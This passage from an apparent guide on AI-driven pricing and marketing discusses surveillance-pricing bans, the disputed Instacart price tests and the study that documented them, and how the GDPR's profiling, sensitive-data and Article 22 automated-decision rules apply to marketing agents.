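The last condition would be hard for a learning agent to meet. Thompson sampling makes random draws, so two customers with identical histories can get different offers. The home-decor retailer's software, which chose among five coupons by predicting each customer's response, had no simple conditions to publish. Under the ban, a company could still let an agent suggest discount rules, but it would have to publish a fixed version of each rule before the agent used it.

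New York City's council also approved a ban on surveillance pricing on November 12, 2026, by 44 votes to 5, with an exception for genuine and transparent discounts. Seattle adopted a ban in October, and New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland already have similar ones, as Smalley reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026).

### Instacart's price tests

The best-documented dispute over AI-run price tests involves Instacart, an American grocery delivery company. It bought the pricing software company Eversight in 2022 and offered retailers Eversight's tools to test their prices. Instacart advertised a 1% to 3% increase in sales and told retailers, "End shoppers are not aware that they’re in an experiment."

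In September 2025, researchers from two campaigning groups and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports had volunteers add the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop to their Instacart baskets at the same time, and repeated this for five shops. Of the 437 people who sent in prices, 193 had records complete enough to analyse. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. A dozen eggs at one shop in Washington, D.C., ranged from $3.99 to $4.79. For items with several prices, the highest averaged 13% above the lowest, and basket totals differed by about 7%.

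The report converts the 7% into a possible difference of $1,200 a year between a family of four that always gets the highest basket price and one that always gets the lowest. If the software reassigned prices at random each week, most of that difference would average out over a year.

The study found no evidence that the price differences were personal. Age, sex, race, income and past use of Instacart had no statistically meaningful connection with what people paid. With fewer than 40 people per shop on average, the researchers could easily have missed a weak connection. Still, the result fits Instacart's account. The House Oversight Democrats' *Letter to Chris Rogers*, addressed to Instacart's chief executive, records the company's position that it assigned prices at random, based on product category and location, and that retailers controlled them.

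New York's act covers only prices set with personal data, so a purely random test might need no label. But if "location" meant the customer's location, it could count as personal data. In January 2026, the attorney general wrote to Instacart asking how it had chosen customers for the tests, and objected that its disclosures were behind a fine-print link instead of beside the prices. Instacart replied that it believed it complied fully (Godoy, 2026, *New York AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Information About Price Tests*).

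Instacart had already ended the tests on December 22, 2025, 13 days after the study appeared and before any court had ruled on them. It still lets retailers and brands test discounts and promotions, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Instacart also agreed that month to refund customers $60 million, but that settlement concerned delivery charges and subscriptions. In October 2026, the FTC ordered Instacart and eight other companies to explain how they set prices. James (2026) points out in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that this is a study, not a finding that anyone broke the law.

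An agent that judged the tests by sales alone could have rated them a success until the study came out. In the expected-loss test described earlier, the public reaction belongs in R, the loss that reversing a change can't recover. The reaction was large even though nobody had shown that the tests were illegal.

### Personal data and decisions about individuals

Using someone's past behaviour to choose a message for them is profiling under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The company needs a legal basis for it, such as the person's consent or a legitimate business interest that the person's rights don't outweigh. Separate EU rules generally require consent for tracking cookies and marketing emails, except emails to existing customers about similar products. Anybody can object to direct marketing at any time, and the company must then stop. Software handles most of these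 duties well by checking each address against a list of consents and objections before sending.

However, a new audience can create a new legal duty. For example, the agent might find that people who read the shop's article about sore knees often buy its most cushioned shoe, and start to target them. Being in that audience may reveal something about a person's health, and the GDPR gives health data special protection, so the shop would usually need to ask for explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection can also cover data from which someone can infer sensitive facts. Because the agent detects only a pattern in page visits, a person should approve any new source of data or any audience built on a sensitive subject.

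Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to requiring a human decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person must still be able to contest the decision and have a human intervene.

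Most marketing falls below this threshold. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, state that targeted advertising doesn't usually reach it, but can if it is intrusive or exploits a known weakness, for example by repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty. Personalised prices could also reach it if they were high enough to keep someone from buying. The shoe shop's choice between a 10% and a 20% coupon for a customer almost certainly doesn't. But if the shop let people pay in instalments and its agent refused some of them credit, Article 22 would probably apply.

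The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the British version of this rule for decisions that don't rely on sensitive data, but kept the right to human intervention. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so companies should check the current text before relying on it.

An automated decision still falls under Article 22 if a person only clicks "approve". According to the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. Similarly, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision under Article 22 if lenders relied on it heavily. Refusals proposed by an agent may therefore still fall under Article 22 if a manager accepts every one.
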